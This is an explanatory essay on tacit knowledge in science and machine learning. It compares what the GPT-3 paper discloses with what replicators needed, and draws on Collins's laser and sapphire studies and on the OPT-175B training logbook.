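# Tacit knowledge in machine learning engineering and the hazard of published papers

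## What does a machine learning paper say, and what does it leave out?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which engineers fit programs to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Researchers announce most of their results in papers, which describe a system, its method and its scores on standard tests. A reader learns from such a paper that the system works and roughly how, but reproducing it is harder. Building a large model also takes code, data, machines and experience, and authors describe only part of this. They withhold some of the rest on purpose, and some is tacit knowledge, the sociologists' term for ability that passes between people through contact and practice and that nobody has put into words.

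The missing part is easiest to see in one well-known paper, OpenAI's 2020 presentation of its language model GPT-3. To read that paper as a set of instructions, a reader first needs to know a few terms.

### How developers build a language model

A language model estimates how likely a piece of text is. Developers first cut the text into tokens, units that may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The model then gives a probability for each token in light of the ones before it. The BigScience Workshop (2024), in *BLOOM*, its account of a large open model, writes this as

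$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything earlier. A model that predicts the next token well can also write, by picking a token, appending it and predicting again.

A neural network computes the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions, whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers mostly use "weights" to mean the same thing. The parameters start at random values. During training, a program feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each round is a step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Compute is the total arithmetic this takes. Hyperparameters are settings that the team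 chooses and training does not adjust, such as the number of layers, the amount of text in a batch, or the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run, from which the run can resume.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole process of building six models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with about 375 billion parameters. The team began by gathering web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and generating about 10 trillion more tokens with other models. It decided how much of each kind of data to use by running small experiments and predicting from them how a full-sized model would score.

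Pretraining comes next. In this stage the model learns to predict the next token, and it uses most of the compute. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Its finished weights fill 758 gigabytes and each processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers had to divide the model. They split individual matrices across the eight processors in each server, because only the links within a server are fast enough for that. Across servers, different groups of processors handled different shares of each batch and combined their results at every step. Machines fail often at this scale, and the team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps.

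Pretraining produces what the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a base model, which is generally not yet fit for practical use. The K2 Team continued training on 1.9 trillion tokens of longer, more carefully selected documents, then began post-training, which shapes the model for particular tasks. For the largest model, the team trained five separate specialist models by trial and automatic scoring, merged them into one, and finished by training it on demonstrations of good behaviour. They evaluated on test problems throughout.

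Along with the weights, the team released 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of training data. Many developers now publish open weights (parameters anyone may download), but the K2 Team observes that they rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind them.

### What the GPT-3 paper states

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported a language model ten times larger than any earlier one that used all its parameters on each token. The model could often perform a task after seeing a few examples in its input. It had no post-training, so the recipe covers only data, pretraining and evaluation, and the paper describes it in more detail than most papers do.

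| Item | What Brown and colleagues report for the largest model |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 175 billion parameters in 96 layers; each token travels between layers as 12,288 numbers (the width); 96 attention heads of size 128, the units that draw on earlier tokens; at most 2,048 tokens of input |
| Batch size | 3.2 million tokens, after a gradual increase from 32,000 |
| Learning rate | Peak of 0.00006, reached over the first 375 million tokens, then falling to a tenth of that by 260 billion |
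| Update rule | The Adam method, with all its constants, a cap of 1.0 on the size of each gradient, and weight decay of 0.1 |
| Length of training | 300 billion tokens |
| Data mixture | 60% filtered Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 22% WebText2 (pages found by scraping links), 8% Books1, 8% Books2, 3% Wikipedia, with rounding |
| Compute | 3.14 × 10²³ operations |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 processors in a Microsoft cluster |

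A reader can check the figures against each other. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and computing the corrections to the parameters triples that to six operations. Six times 174.6 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens is 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

Brown and colleagues also describe much of their filtering. They trained a simple classifier to tell pages resembling their trusted collections from raw Common Crawl, used it to score every page, and kept a page only if a random draw exceeded one minus its score. They name the type of classifier, the software that prepared its inputs, and the distribution behind the random draw, and they give that distribution's one constant. They also name the tool they then used to remove near-duplicate documents. They leave out the trained classifier and the degree of similarity at which two documents counted as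 duplicates. In *OPT*, which describes an effort at Meta to build a comparable model, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) give their similarity threshold as 0.95 on a standard scale from zero to one.

### What a team repeating GPT-3 would still need

OpenAI plainly had some of the missing items and could have published them. The largest is the training code. OpenAI's public repository for the paper, *GPT-3*, lists text samples, test data, language statistics and a description of the model, but no training code or weights. The paper also doesn't identify the contents of the two book collections, which would have taken one sentence. Brown and colleagues call them "internet-based books corpora" and give their sizes, 12 and 55 billion tokens, but say little else about them. This is withheld knowledge, in the sense that its holders could have written it down and did not, though the paper gives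 no reason for the omission.

The GPT-3 paper also leaves out the number of processors and the length of the training run, and the omission measurably affected a later estimate of the energy used. *Carbontracker* (2020) based its estimate on the published operation count. It had to assume a particular version of the V100, a typical data-centre overhead, and that every processor ran at its peak speed of 130 trillion operations per second. Under those assumptions, training would have taken about 310 processors 90 days and used 189 megawatt-hours of electricity. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) used measurements from OpenAI and arrived at 1,287 megawatt-hours, almost seven times as much. Power draw explains only a little of the difference, since OpenAI measured 330 watts per processor and the earlier estimate used a rated 250. Most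 of the difference must come from speed, with the processors delivering something like a fifth of their peak. A team relying on the GPT-3 paper alone would have planned for far too small a run, unless it already knew how far real clusters fall short of the manufacturer's figures.

Other gaps exist because the authors could assume that a competent reader would fill them. Brown and colleagues refer to the paper on GPT-2, the previous model, for the starting values of the weights. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from a script in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public training code. A competent reader can also correct some misprints. The GPT-3 paper lists a width of 5,140 for its 13-billion-parameter model, but width normally equals the number of attention heads times their size, and 40 times 128 is 5,120. Zhang and colleagues used 5,120. The row for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is harder to correct,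 because 24 heads of size 128 make 3,072 and the printed width is 2,048. That could be an error or a deliberate choice, and the paper doesn't make clear which. Zhang and colleagues gave their own model of that size 32 heads.

Whether a detail is trivial depends on the reader. The filtering rule calls a function from NumPy, a common numerical library, that draws from a "Pareto" distribution. NumPy's version starts at zero, so with the published constant the rule keeps a page scoring 0.9 about 42% of the time and a page scoring zero about once in 500. The Pareto distribution in most textbooks starts at one, and a rule programmed with that version would keep every page. An engineer who uses NumPy daily would never make this mistake, or would see how much data came through and catch it within minutes.

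The paper says little about the know-how needed to run the training. It has only two or three sentences on how the model was divided among processors, yet its list of contributions credits two people with an early version of that scheme, another with the memory savings that allowed training in low-precision arithmetic, another with fast low-level code for the processors, and six with tuning OpenAI's clusters. One researcher experimented with loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor so that very small corrections do not round to zero. The body of the paper does not explain what that researcher tried or what worked. Brown and colleagues also do not mention any crashes, restarts or abandoned runs, so a reader cannot tell whether they had few or left them out.

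The one mishap they report is a bug in their filter that left some test questions in the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the bug's effect and dropped several tests from the results. The bug affected whether the scores were valid, which is what reviewers and readers judge. A crashed run does not affect the scores, though knowing about it would help somebody attempting the same thing.

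*K2-Horizon* does include some of this material. Every 30 minutes, a program read the last 35 minutes of training loss. If the loss exceeded 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 on at least one of them, the program relaunched the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. A looser test only triggered a notification to staff. Sudden jumps in the loss, known as loss spikes, occurred throughout the run. In the first phase of pretraining the largest model, 69% of them fell on stretches that the team later discarded when it resumed from an earlier checkpoint, so those spikes did not affect the finished model.

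So at least part of this practical skill can be written into a document, or even a program. But the K2 Team warns that the thresholds fit the loss range of one run and need retuning if that range shifts. Retuning them requires knowing what is normal for the model at hand, which can't be learned from the published numbers. Choosing a batch size also takes judgment. In small trials at three model widths, halving the batch lowered the final training loss each time, by between 2.7% and 5.1%. On fresh text, the loss improved by about 1% or less at two widths and got slightly worse at the third. The team halved the batch anyway, but a table of final settings would list only the batch size they chose.

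Some gaps don't fit clearly into one of these groups. Brown and colleagues printed the exact wording of their test questions for each task. Zhang and colleagues still could not reproduce GPT-3's published result on one reading test, even when they ran the questions on a GPT-3 model through OpenAI's paid service. They suspected that the evaluation methods differed. Readers can't tell from the paper alone whether OpenAI withheld any such difference, thought it too obvious to mention, or never noticed it. The reason for leaving out failed runs is equally unclear.

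### When is a paper dangerous?

What papers include and omit matters to more than scientists because some results can cause harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, in which a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. Bostrom argues that a suitably prepared developer may need only the idea, because the details can be worked out, and that sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in repeating it.

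The GPT-3 paper contains pages of exact settings and a demonstration that a much larger model of a familiar design gains new abilities. It discusses how people might misuse text from such models, for spam, phishing or misinformation, but not what other developers might do with the published method. For a laboratory with its own cluster and staff who had trained large models before, the demonstration may have been more useful than all the settings. A group with neither could have known every setting and still been unable to build a model. Outside teams with and without that kind of preparation did try to match GPT-3. It remains an open question how dangerous a paper is when acting on it takes knowledge it does not contain.

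## What is tacit knowledge, and how does it show up in science?

The modern idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. His best-known statement of it is that "we can know more than we can tell" (from a 1967 book, quoted in Thornton, 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*).

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the example of cycling. Someone who can stay upright on a bicycle must in some sense know how to coordinate the muscles involved. Yet most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and some ride well despite having a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi argues that cyclists attend to the riding and only rely on the small movements that make it up. Attending to those movements would spoil the performance, much as a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Polanyi thought the same was true of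 intellectual skills. A medical student can memorise a textbook's list of symptoms and still have to learn at the bedside what the disease looks like.

Polanyi accepts that someone could film the cyclist and work out which movements matter. He even supplied a formula for part of the task: a rider moving at speed $v$ who tips by an angle $\alpha$ should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to $v^2/\alpha$. But people could ride before anyone had worked this out, and nobody learns to ride by applying it. A learner who has practised each movement separately still has to find the knack of combining them. Although people teach skills all the time, Polanyi argues that instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher was unable to say.

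Thornton notes that the slogan could mean either that people cannot tell what they know at a given moment or that they can never tell it. The difference matters to readers of a published paper because, in the first case, the researchers may later be able to explain what they left out, as they come to understand their own work better. Polanyi argued mostly from everyday skills and experiments in perception. The sociologist Harry Collins went into laboratories to see what happens when scientists try to copy each other's work.

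### The laser that nobody built from a paper

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. This was difficult because an electric current in dense gas tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning, but the current must spread evenly for the laser to work. Nobody had got much beyond half an atmosphere until a Canadian defence laboratory built a carbon dioxide laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure. The laboratory used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the current across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. The laser was working in early 1968 but stayed classified until the laboratory announced it in early 1970 as the Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser.

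*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how other laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would already have. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. So a shortage of money or equipment can't explain much of the trouble laboratories had building the laser.

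In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He found them by asking each group who else was working on the problem. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, and found no others. He interviewed the scientists at length, toured their laboratories, and later did interviews at the five North American laboratories where the technique had originated. Success was easy to recognise because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

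Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The groups that succeeded had all learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, and in four of them someone had temporarily gone to work elsewhere. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both failed.

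A visit did not guarantee success either. Groups often failed after returning home and had to go back or telephone. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Hosts could not always have helped, because they did not understand the device well themselves. One developer told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

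Collins gave the best-known explanation for the failures much later, in the *Physics Today* interview. He said the trouble lay in the wire, or lead, between the top electrode and the capacitor, the heavy component that stores charge and releases it as a pulse. Every wire has some inductance, which slows changes in current, and a longer wire has more. A circuit diagram doesn't show how long a lead should be, so builders who worked from the diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench and ran a wire up to the electrode. That wire was too long, and its high inductance kept the laser from firing. Builders who had visited a working laser had seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode on an awkward metal frame, and they built a frame too.

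The 1974 paper complicates this story, and it doesn't mention the leads. In 2021 Collins said the journals had carried very good information about how to build the laser, but in 1974 he wrote that the early articles were meant to do little more than claim priority. Some of the scientists he interviewed thought those articles would have hindered a builder more than they helped. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something and never enough for anyone else to do it. Many of the British groups also saw each other as competitors. They let visitors in and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. The TEA laser case therefore involves both tacit and withheld knowledge, and we can't tell from Collins's interviews how much of the trouble came from each.

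Collins recalls in *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018) that he had never heard of tacit knowledge until a referee told him he was writing about it. He had been thinking of laser builders as people learning a language.

### Twenty years of disagreement over sapphire

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a case in which, by the end, both sides were working together in the same room. It concerned a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor,

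$$Q = \pi f \tau$$

where $f$ is the number of vibrations per second and $\tau$ is the time in seconds for the vibration to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. The crystals in question vibrated about 40,000 times a second. A $Q$ of $4 \times 10^8$ then means a $\tau$ of about 53 minutes, and a $Q$ of $5 \times 10^7$ means about seven minutes. (Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, which can't be right at that frequency.) The figure mattered to physicists who were designing detectors for gravitational waves, because mirrors with a high $Q$ add less noise to the signal.

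Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values up to $4 \times 10^8$ for about twenty years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about $5 \times 10^7$, an eighth of the Russian figure. Some Western scientists began to doubt the Russian measurements. Others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, perhaps grown for military use, and the Moscow group did nothing to correct that impression.

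To make the measurement, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread or wire, clamps the ends above it, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and tracks the decay with a laser. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the reading, and very few faults could raise it. Western physicists therefore had some reason to take a high Russian figure seriously, since an honest mistake would most likely have produced a low one.

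In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, trying twenty different arrangements of the suspension, but never measured a $Q$ above about $2 \times 10^7$. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned the next summer with another crystal. In mid-June 1999, after a week in which the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a $Q$ above $10^8$, the first in the West. They got a similar result from an American-grown crystal, so the high $Q$ did not depend on using Russian sapphire. A Glasgow physicist who had been present during the visits then repeated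 the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

Groups could also succeed without the visits. Collins reports that in July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned having replicated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire.

### What passed between Moscow and Glasgow

In the sapphire article, Collins defines tacit knowledge broadly, as things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. He divides it into five kinds.

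| Kind | Why it does not reach a reader | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The experimenter keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | A poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs. Glasgow had pumped for about two and a half hours before each run, and Checkhov took half as long |
| Mismatched salience | Any number of variables might matter. The two sides think about different ones, so one doesn't tell and the other doesn't ask | Glasgow used threads as long as those planned for full-sized detectors. Checkhov used the shortest he could, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy |
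| Ostensive | Showing, pointing or touching conveys it, and words and pictures do not | The clamp must grip the thread sharply without cutting it. Glasgow learned how much care this took by watching Checkhov adjust it again and again |
| Unrecognised | The experimenter does something important without realising it, and a visitor picks up the habit | Some of what mattered in choosing and preparing the thread became clear to both groups only as the work went on |
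| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language grammatically | None, because both groups already shared the same general language of science |

Concealed knowledge, as Collins defines it, includes what the previous section called withheld knowledge, as well as details that a journal had no space for. He doesn't find it philosophically interesting, but it is at least as important as the other kinds to someone who wants to know what a paper reveals, because its holders could publish it at any time.

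The boundaries between the kinds are loose. Collins isn't sure whether the vacuum and the length of the thread were cases of concealment or of mismatched salience, and he puts the greasing of the thread under three headings. Braginsky and two colleagues had written in a 1985 book that a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal is important. They suggested pork fat but did not say how much to use. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Checkhov greased a thick thread with lard, wiped it, and hung the crystal in it so that it left a faint ring. He then hung the crystal again with a finer thread resting in that ring. One Glasgow physicist could look at the ring and judge that there was not quite enough grease, which would explain a slightly low reading. Checkhov's quicker method was to run the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or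 behind his ear. The Glasgow group tried this and found that the results depended on who did it, so they began to record in their notebooks which colleague had greased each thread.

### How a difficult skill becomes ordinary

Most difficult techniques become easier over time, and Collins describes four ways this happens. Through personal contact, people notice what they had been missing, which resolves the problems of concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and ostensive knowledge. Unrecognised knowledge can become explicit as the science advances, and people can then pass it on without meeting. Some skills spread through a community by contact but remain tacit, so many scientists can do something that none of them can put into words. Finally, someone can build a skill into a device that works when switched on.

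By the time Collins wrote about the TEA laser, it had started down the last of these paths. Two Canadian firms had bought rights to versions of the design and were manufacturing it, with engineers' drawings and continuing advice from the laboratories that developed it. One British laboratory had bought a finished laser after failing to build its own, so it no longer needed to know about the leads. Software can also spare people who train language models from needing such knowledge, as Nvidia's public script did for the Meta team that needed starting values for its weights.

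### Why it helps to know that something works

The Glasgow group never saw a high reading in 1998, in Moscow or at home, and they failed repeatedly with a crystal they had been told was good. They still believed the Russian result. When Collins pressed the group's leader on this, he said that after working beside Checkhov for a week, it was clear that everything Checkhov said would turn out to be right. Whenever Checkhov predicted that a change would make the reading worse, it did.

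Confidence of this kind helps a copier who keeps failing decide whether to go on. One physicist told Collins about building helium-neon lasers as laboratory projects. Lining one up took so much patience that nobody would have believed it could work without knowing that others had, but "once you know it will go you can do it". The inventors of the TEA laser had no such assurance and carried on by trial and error, although people had told them, in speech and in writing, that the principle could not possibly work.

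The effect is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a copier starts with a probability $q$ that the reported result is real, and believes that if it is real, each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, then after $n$ failures Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{real} \mid n\ \text{failures}) = \frac{q(1-p)^n}{q(1-p)^n + (1-q)}$$

If each attempt to copy a real result has a one-in-twenty chance of success, a copier who began 50% confident that the result was real should be 26% confident after twenty failures, and might reasonably stop. One who began at 99% should still be at 97%. But if that second copier had expected half of all attempts to succeed, the same twenty failures would leave about one chance in ten thousand that the result was real. (Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from them, but the comparison holds roughly.) So a copier needs to know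 how hard the result is to reproduce, as well as that someone has done it.

The Glasgow group said the main thing they learned from Checkhov was patience. They used to run the experiment for a morning, get the same $Q$ several times and accept it as the true value. Checkhov would keep changing small things for days before he believed such a figure. Collins compares the measurement to golf, which stays difficult after the first good shot, rather than to riding a bicycle.

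This sort of knowledge fits easily into a paper, and Collins proposes that scientists publish it. In his made-up example, scientists briefly state that their first result took 17 months and around 165 runs of about a day each. They add that measuring a new sample now takes around 7 runs of about 2 hours each, and that the number of runs varies from 1 to 13. A diagram could show the spread over the last ten samples. A reader on a thirtieth failed run would then know that this was normal. Collins concedes that under present conventions such a statement would look like weakness, because scientists write as though their results came without effort. The GPT-3 paper followed this convention and mentions no failed runs.

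The proposal has an obvious drawback when a result might be misused, because an honest account of the difficulty would encourage anyone prepared to persist. Collins was writing about gravitational-wave detectors, so he had no reason to discuss this drawback. The same account could also put off people without the time or money for 165 runs.

### Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge

Collins came to think that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (magazine extract, quoted in Kiesling, 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). Collins's 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, reclassifies tacit knowledge into three types by what keeps it from being written down. Thornton reports that Collins calls these types weak, medium and strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit.

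Relational tacit knowledge is the weak type. According to the publisher's description at Chicago Reference, it consists of things that people could describe in principle if someone made the effort. It stays tacit because of who talks to whom, what they choose to tell and what they think is worth mentioning. On this definition, it includes secrets, the long leads and the short threads. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that Collins finds this type of less theoretical interest than the collective type. Lynch studies it anyway because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be.

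Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work, and balancing on a bicycle is the standard example. Collins argues that much of it is tacit only for humans. No person can react fast enough to ride by following Polanyi's formula, but a robot might, so Collins concludes that this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that this confuses a task with a person's knowledge of how to do it. A skilled typist knows where the keys are in the same way whether or not a typing machine exists. That seems right about typists, but someone who only wants the typing done will care more about whether the machine exists.

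Collective tacit knowledge is the strong type, which Collins locates in society rather than in individuals. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins describes individuals as parasites on it. The clearest example is the ability to speak a language, since people acquire it only by living among speakers. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disputes that collective tacit knowledge exists, arguing that an account of how people come to understand each other through social life can explain the same abilities without anything collective. The dispute has little bearing on the laboratory cases, because Collins found no transfer of uncognised knowledge between Moscow and Glasgow.

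### Were the papers just missing some details?

A sceptic can accept everything that happened in these laboratories and still deny that it takes a special concept to explain it. On this view, the builders failed because the articles were bad, and "tacit knowledge" is a grand name for careless or secretive writing. One more sentence, "keep the lead from the capacitor short", would have saved them, and "use lard, and wipe most of it off" might have helped Glasgow a good deal. Thornton instead questions whether there was any knowledge involved. The early builders used short leads because they were copying a design, and Thornton asks how this can count as tacit knowledge if nobody knew that the length mattered.

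Whether short leads count as knowledge or as a lucky habit makes little difference to the question of what a paper passes on, since visitors picked them up and readers did not. Thornton's point also counts against the sceptic, because authors cannot write about something they haven't noticed. Writing everything down would not solve this, because a new apparatus has any number of features that might matter and a reader cannot tell which ones do.

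Extra detail can even do harm. One laboratory gave others the equations for the exact curve of its laser's electrodes, and the impression that these had to be cut very precisely. One British group found the machining impossible. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The group that failed had complete instructions but did not know that precision was unnecessary. Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

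The sapphire case is harder for the sceptic, because several of the crucial details were already in print. The 1985 book recommended the fatty film and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. The importance of the clamp was also known. Collins points out that a reader could easily take the short thread for a draughtsman's simplification, and that someone told the clamp is important still doesn't know how many days to spend adjusting it.

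The sceptic is still right about a good deal. Once someone had noticed each of these things, it could be written down, and Collins has since written down most of them. Even the right amount of grease might be measurable with a good enough balance. Collins's definition allows for this, since it includes knowledge that nobody has yet set out, and his relational type consists entirely of such knowledge. So the two studies show that experts in a new field left out things that mattered without knowing it, and that readers could not tell what was missing. They do not show that any of this knowledge was impossible to write down. The studies are also small, and Collins says he chose the TEA laser partly because it suited his argument. The field was new, so few of the scientists had picked up the relevant skills as students, and the skills were visible in the apparatus.

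By 1974 someone had published the kind of article the sceptic asks for, with scale drawings, electrical layouts, coordinates, photographs, instructions for making a special cutting tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build a TEA laser from it, and Collins did not yet know how the attempt would end. The group first telephoned the authors to check the printed tolerances. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have someone else do the machining.

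## What went wrong when outside teams trained models as large as GPT-3?

Collins had to piece together the laser builders' failures from interviews. Engineers who tried to match GPT-3 in 2021 and 2022 left better evidence, because several teams published logbooks with dated records of their failures, changes and restarts. *Resources* (2024), a reading list for engineers, includes logbooks for OPT-175B from Meta, BLOOM from the BigScience collaboration and GLM-130B from Tsinghua University. Meta wrote in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it released its logbook to help other researchers build on the work.

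### Keeping 992 processors running

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, the first-named author of the OPT paper. Meta had given five engineers about 1,000 Nvidia A100 processors for three months, starting in autumn 2021. The engineers calculated that training on 300 billion tokens would take 33 days without interruption, leaving about two months to design and test the model.

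The full run used 992 processors. Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures forced them to restart it by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Each time, they paused the training, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty server, set it aside and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers, many more than the manual restarts could account for. From this they estimate that the software restarted the run by itself at least 70 more times, which brings the total to almost two restarts a day.

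The work took 63 days, from the first launch on 5 November 2021 to the end on 6 January 2022, though Zhang elsewhere gives 56 and may have left out an abandoned first attempt. The computation itself needed 33 days, so the cluster was training usefully for roughly 52 to 59 percent of the time. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes a warning from the logbook: "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." At that rate, the lost days cost between $1.4 million and $1.8 million.

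A failed server delays training but does not damage the model, because the checkpoint preserves it. The team also had to deal with divergence, in which the training loss climbs and does not come back down. Many of their divergences involved how the processors stored numbers.

### How a 16-bit number overflows

Computers usually store a number with a fractional part in 32 bits. Developers of large models do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits, which takes half the memory and runs faster. In both cases, one bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent that sets how large or small the number can be, and the rest hold a fraction that sets how precise it is. Two 16-bit formats divide the bits differently between the exponent and the fraction.

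| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.001 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.39 × 10³⁸ | about 0.008 |
| fp32 (32 bits) | 8 | 23 | about 3.40 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0000001 |

In fp16, 255 × 255 is 65,025, which just fits. But 256 × 256 is 65,536, which is over the limit, so the processor records infinity instead. This is an overflow. Further arithmetic on an infinity can produce results that are not numbers at all, and these spread through the network. In bf16 the same multiplication is harmless. (Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* uses 255 × 255 as its example of an overflow, which is one step too early.)

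Gradients, the correction signals for each parameter, can also be too small for fp16. Its smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000001 rounds to zero and that parameter stops learning. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a factor such as 1,024, which the program divides out before it updates the weights. But if the factor is 65,536, a gradient of 1 overflows. Training programs therefore raise the factor after a stretch without overflows and lower it when one occurs. If the gradients keep growing, the factor keeps falling until the small gradients round to zero again or the program reaches a preset minimum and stops.

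The bf16 format covers a wide range of values but stores them with low precision. Adding 0.001 to 1 in bf16 gives 1, so a parameter with a value of 1 could receive a thousand such corrections without changing. The BLOOM team avoided this by keeping a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where small corrections add up, and using the 16-bit copy only for the calculations between updates. The OPT team used fp16 and kept no 32-bit copy of the weights.

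### The first attempt at OPT-175B, launch by launch

The OPT team spent October 2021 on about ten trial runs. They began with settings from other models at their own laboratory, changed a few, reversed some of those changes, and moved towards the settings in the GPT-3 paper. A bug in their code for tensor parallelism, the splitting of matrices among processors, wasted some of this work. Such a bug can alter the arithmetic without stopping the program, so it can be mistaken for a bad choice of settings. The engineers also found stray escape characters (marks that programs insert into text) in the data. The model had been lowering its loss by learning to predict them, so the loss curve looked healthy even though the model was learning little of use.

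Launch 11, in November, was the first attempt at the actual training run. The peak learning rate was 0.0003, five times GPT-3's, and the cap on the gradient was 2.5, compared with GPT-3's 1.0. Training became unstable within a few hundred steps. Zhang later went through the launches in a talk at Stanford, and Fu (2023) circulated the abstract in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*.

The engineers cut the learning rate to 0.000075 for launch 11.1 and lowered the gradient cap to 1.5 for 11.2. They needed 11.3 only because of a memory error in a processor. They tested the model less often in 11.4 to save time. The gradients were still jumping, so they lowered the cap again in 11.5, to GPT-3's value.

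After that the run got worse. In 11.6 the program skipped any batch whose gradient exceeded 1.0, which helped little. In 11.7 the team changed the data and adopted two more of GPT-3's settings. In 11.8 they undid one of those settings and removed the cap. In 11.9 they restored the cap and set the learning rate to 0.00006, the same as GPT-3's.

In 11.10 they changed the arithmetic itself. To decide how much one token should draw on another, the model multiplies two lists of 128 numbers together pair by pair, adds up the products and divides the sum by √128, about 11.3. Suppose the sum is 80,000. The final answer, about 7,070, fits easily in fp16, but the sum overflows before the program can divide it. The engineers used the identity

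$$n(A \cdot B) = (\sqrt{n}\,A) \cdot (\sqrt{n}\,B)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two lists and $n$ is the scaling factor, here $1/\sqrt{128}$. Shrinking both lists beforehand gives the same answer and avoids the large sum. They also replaced a function called GELU, which the network applies to its intermediate values, because a common formula for it contains a cube, and the cube of 41 is already 68,921. Its replacement, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

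Training then continued, but the team could not tell whether the model was learning anything. By mid-November they had no strong evidence that this line of settings would ever work, and they needed more than a month of computing before the end of the year. They abandoned launch 11 and started launch 12 with settings as close as they could get to those in the GPT-3 paper and in Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The two sources agreed, and there was some evidence that other teams had trained larger models this way. The same kind of assurance had kept Collins's physicists going. The team's main departure from the published settings was the learning rate, which they set at 0.00012, twice GPT-3's.

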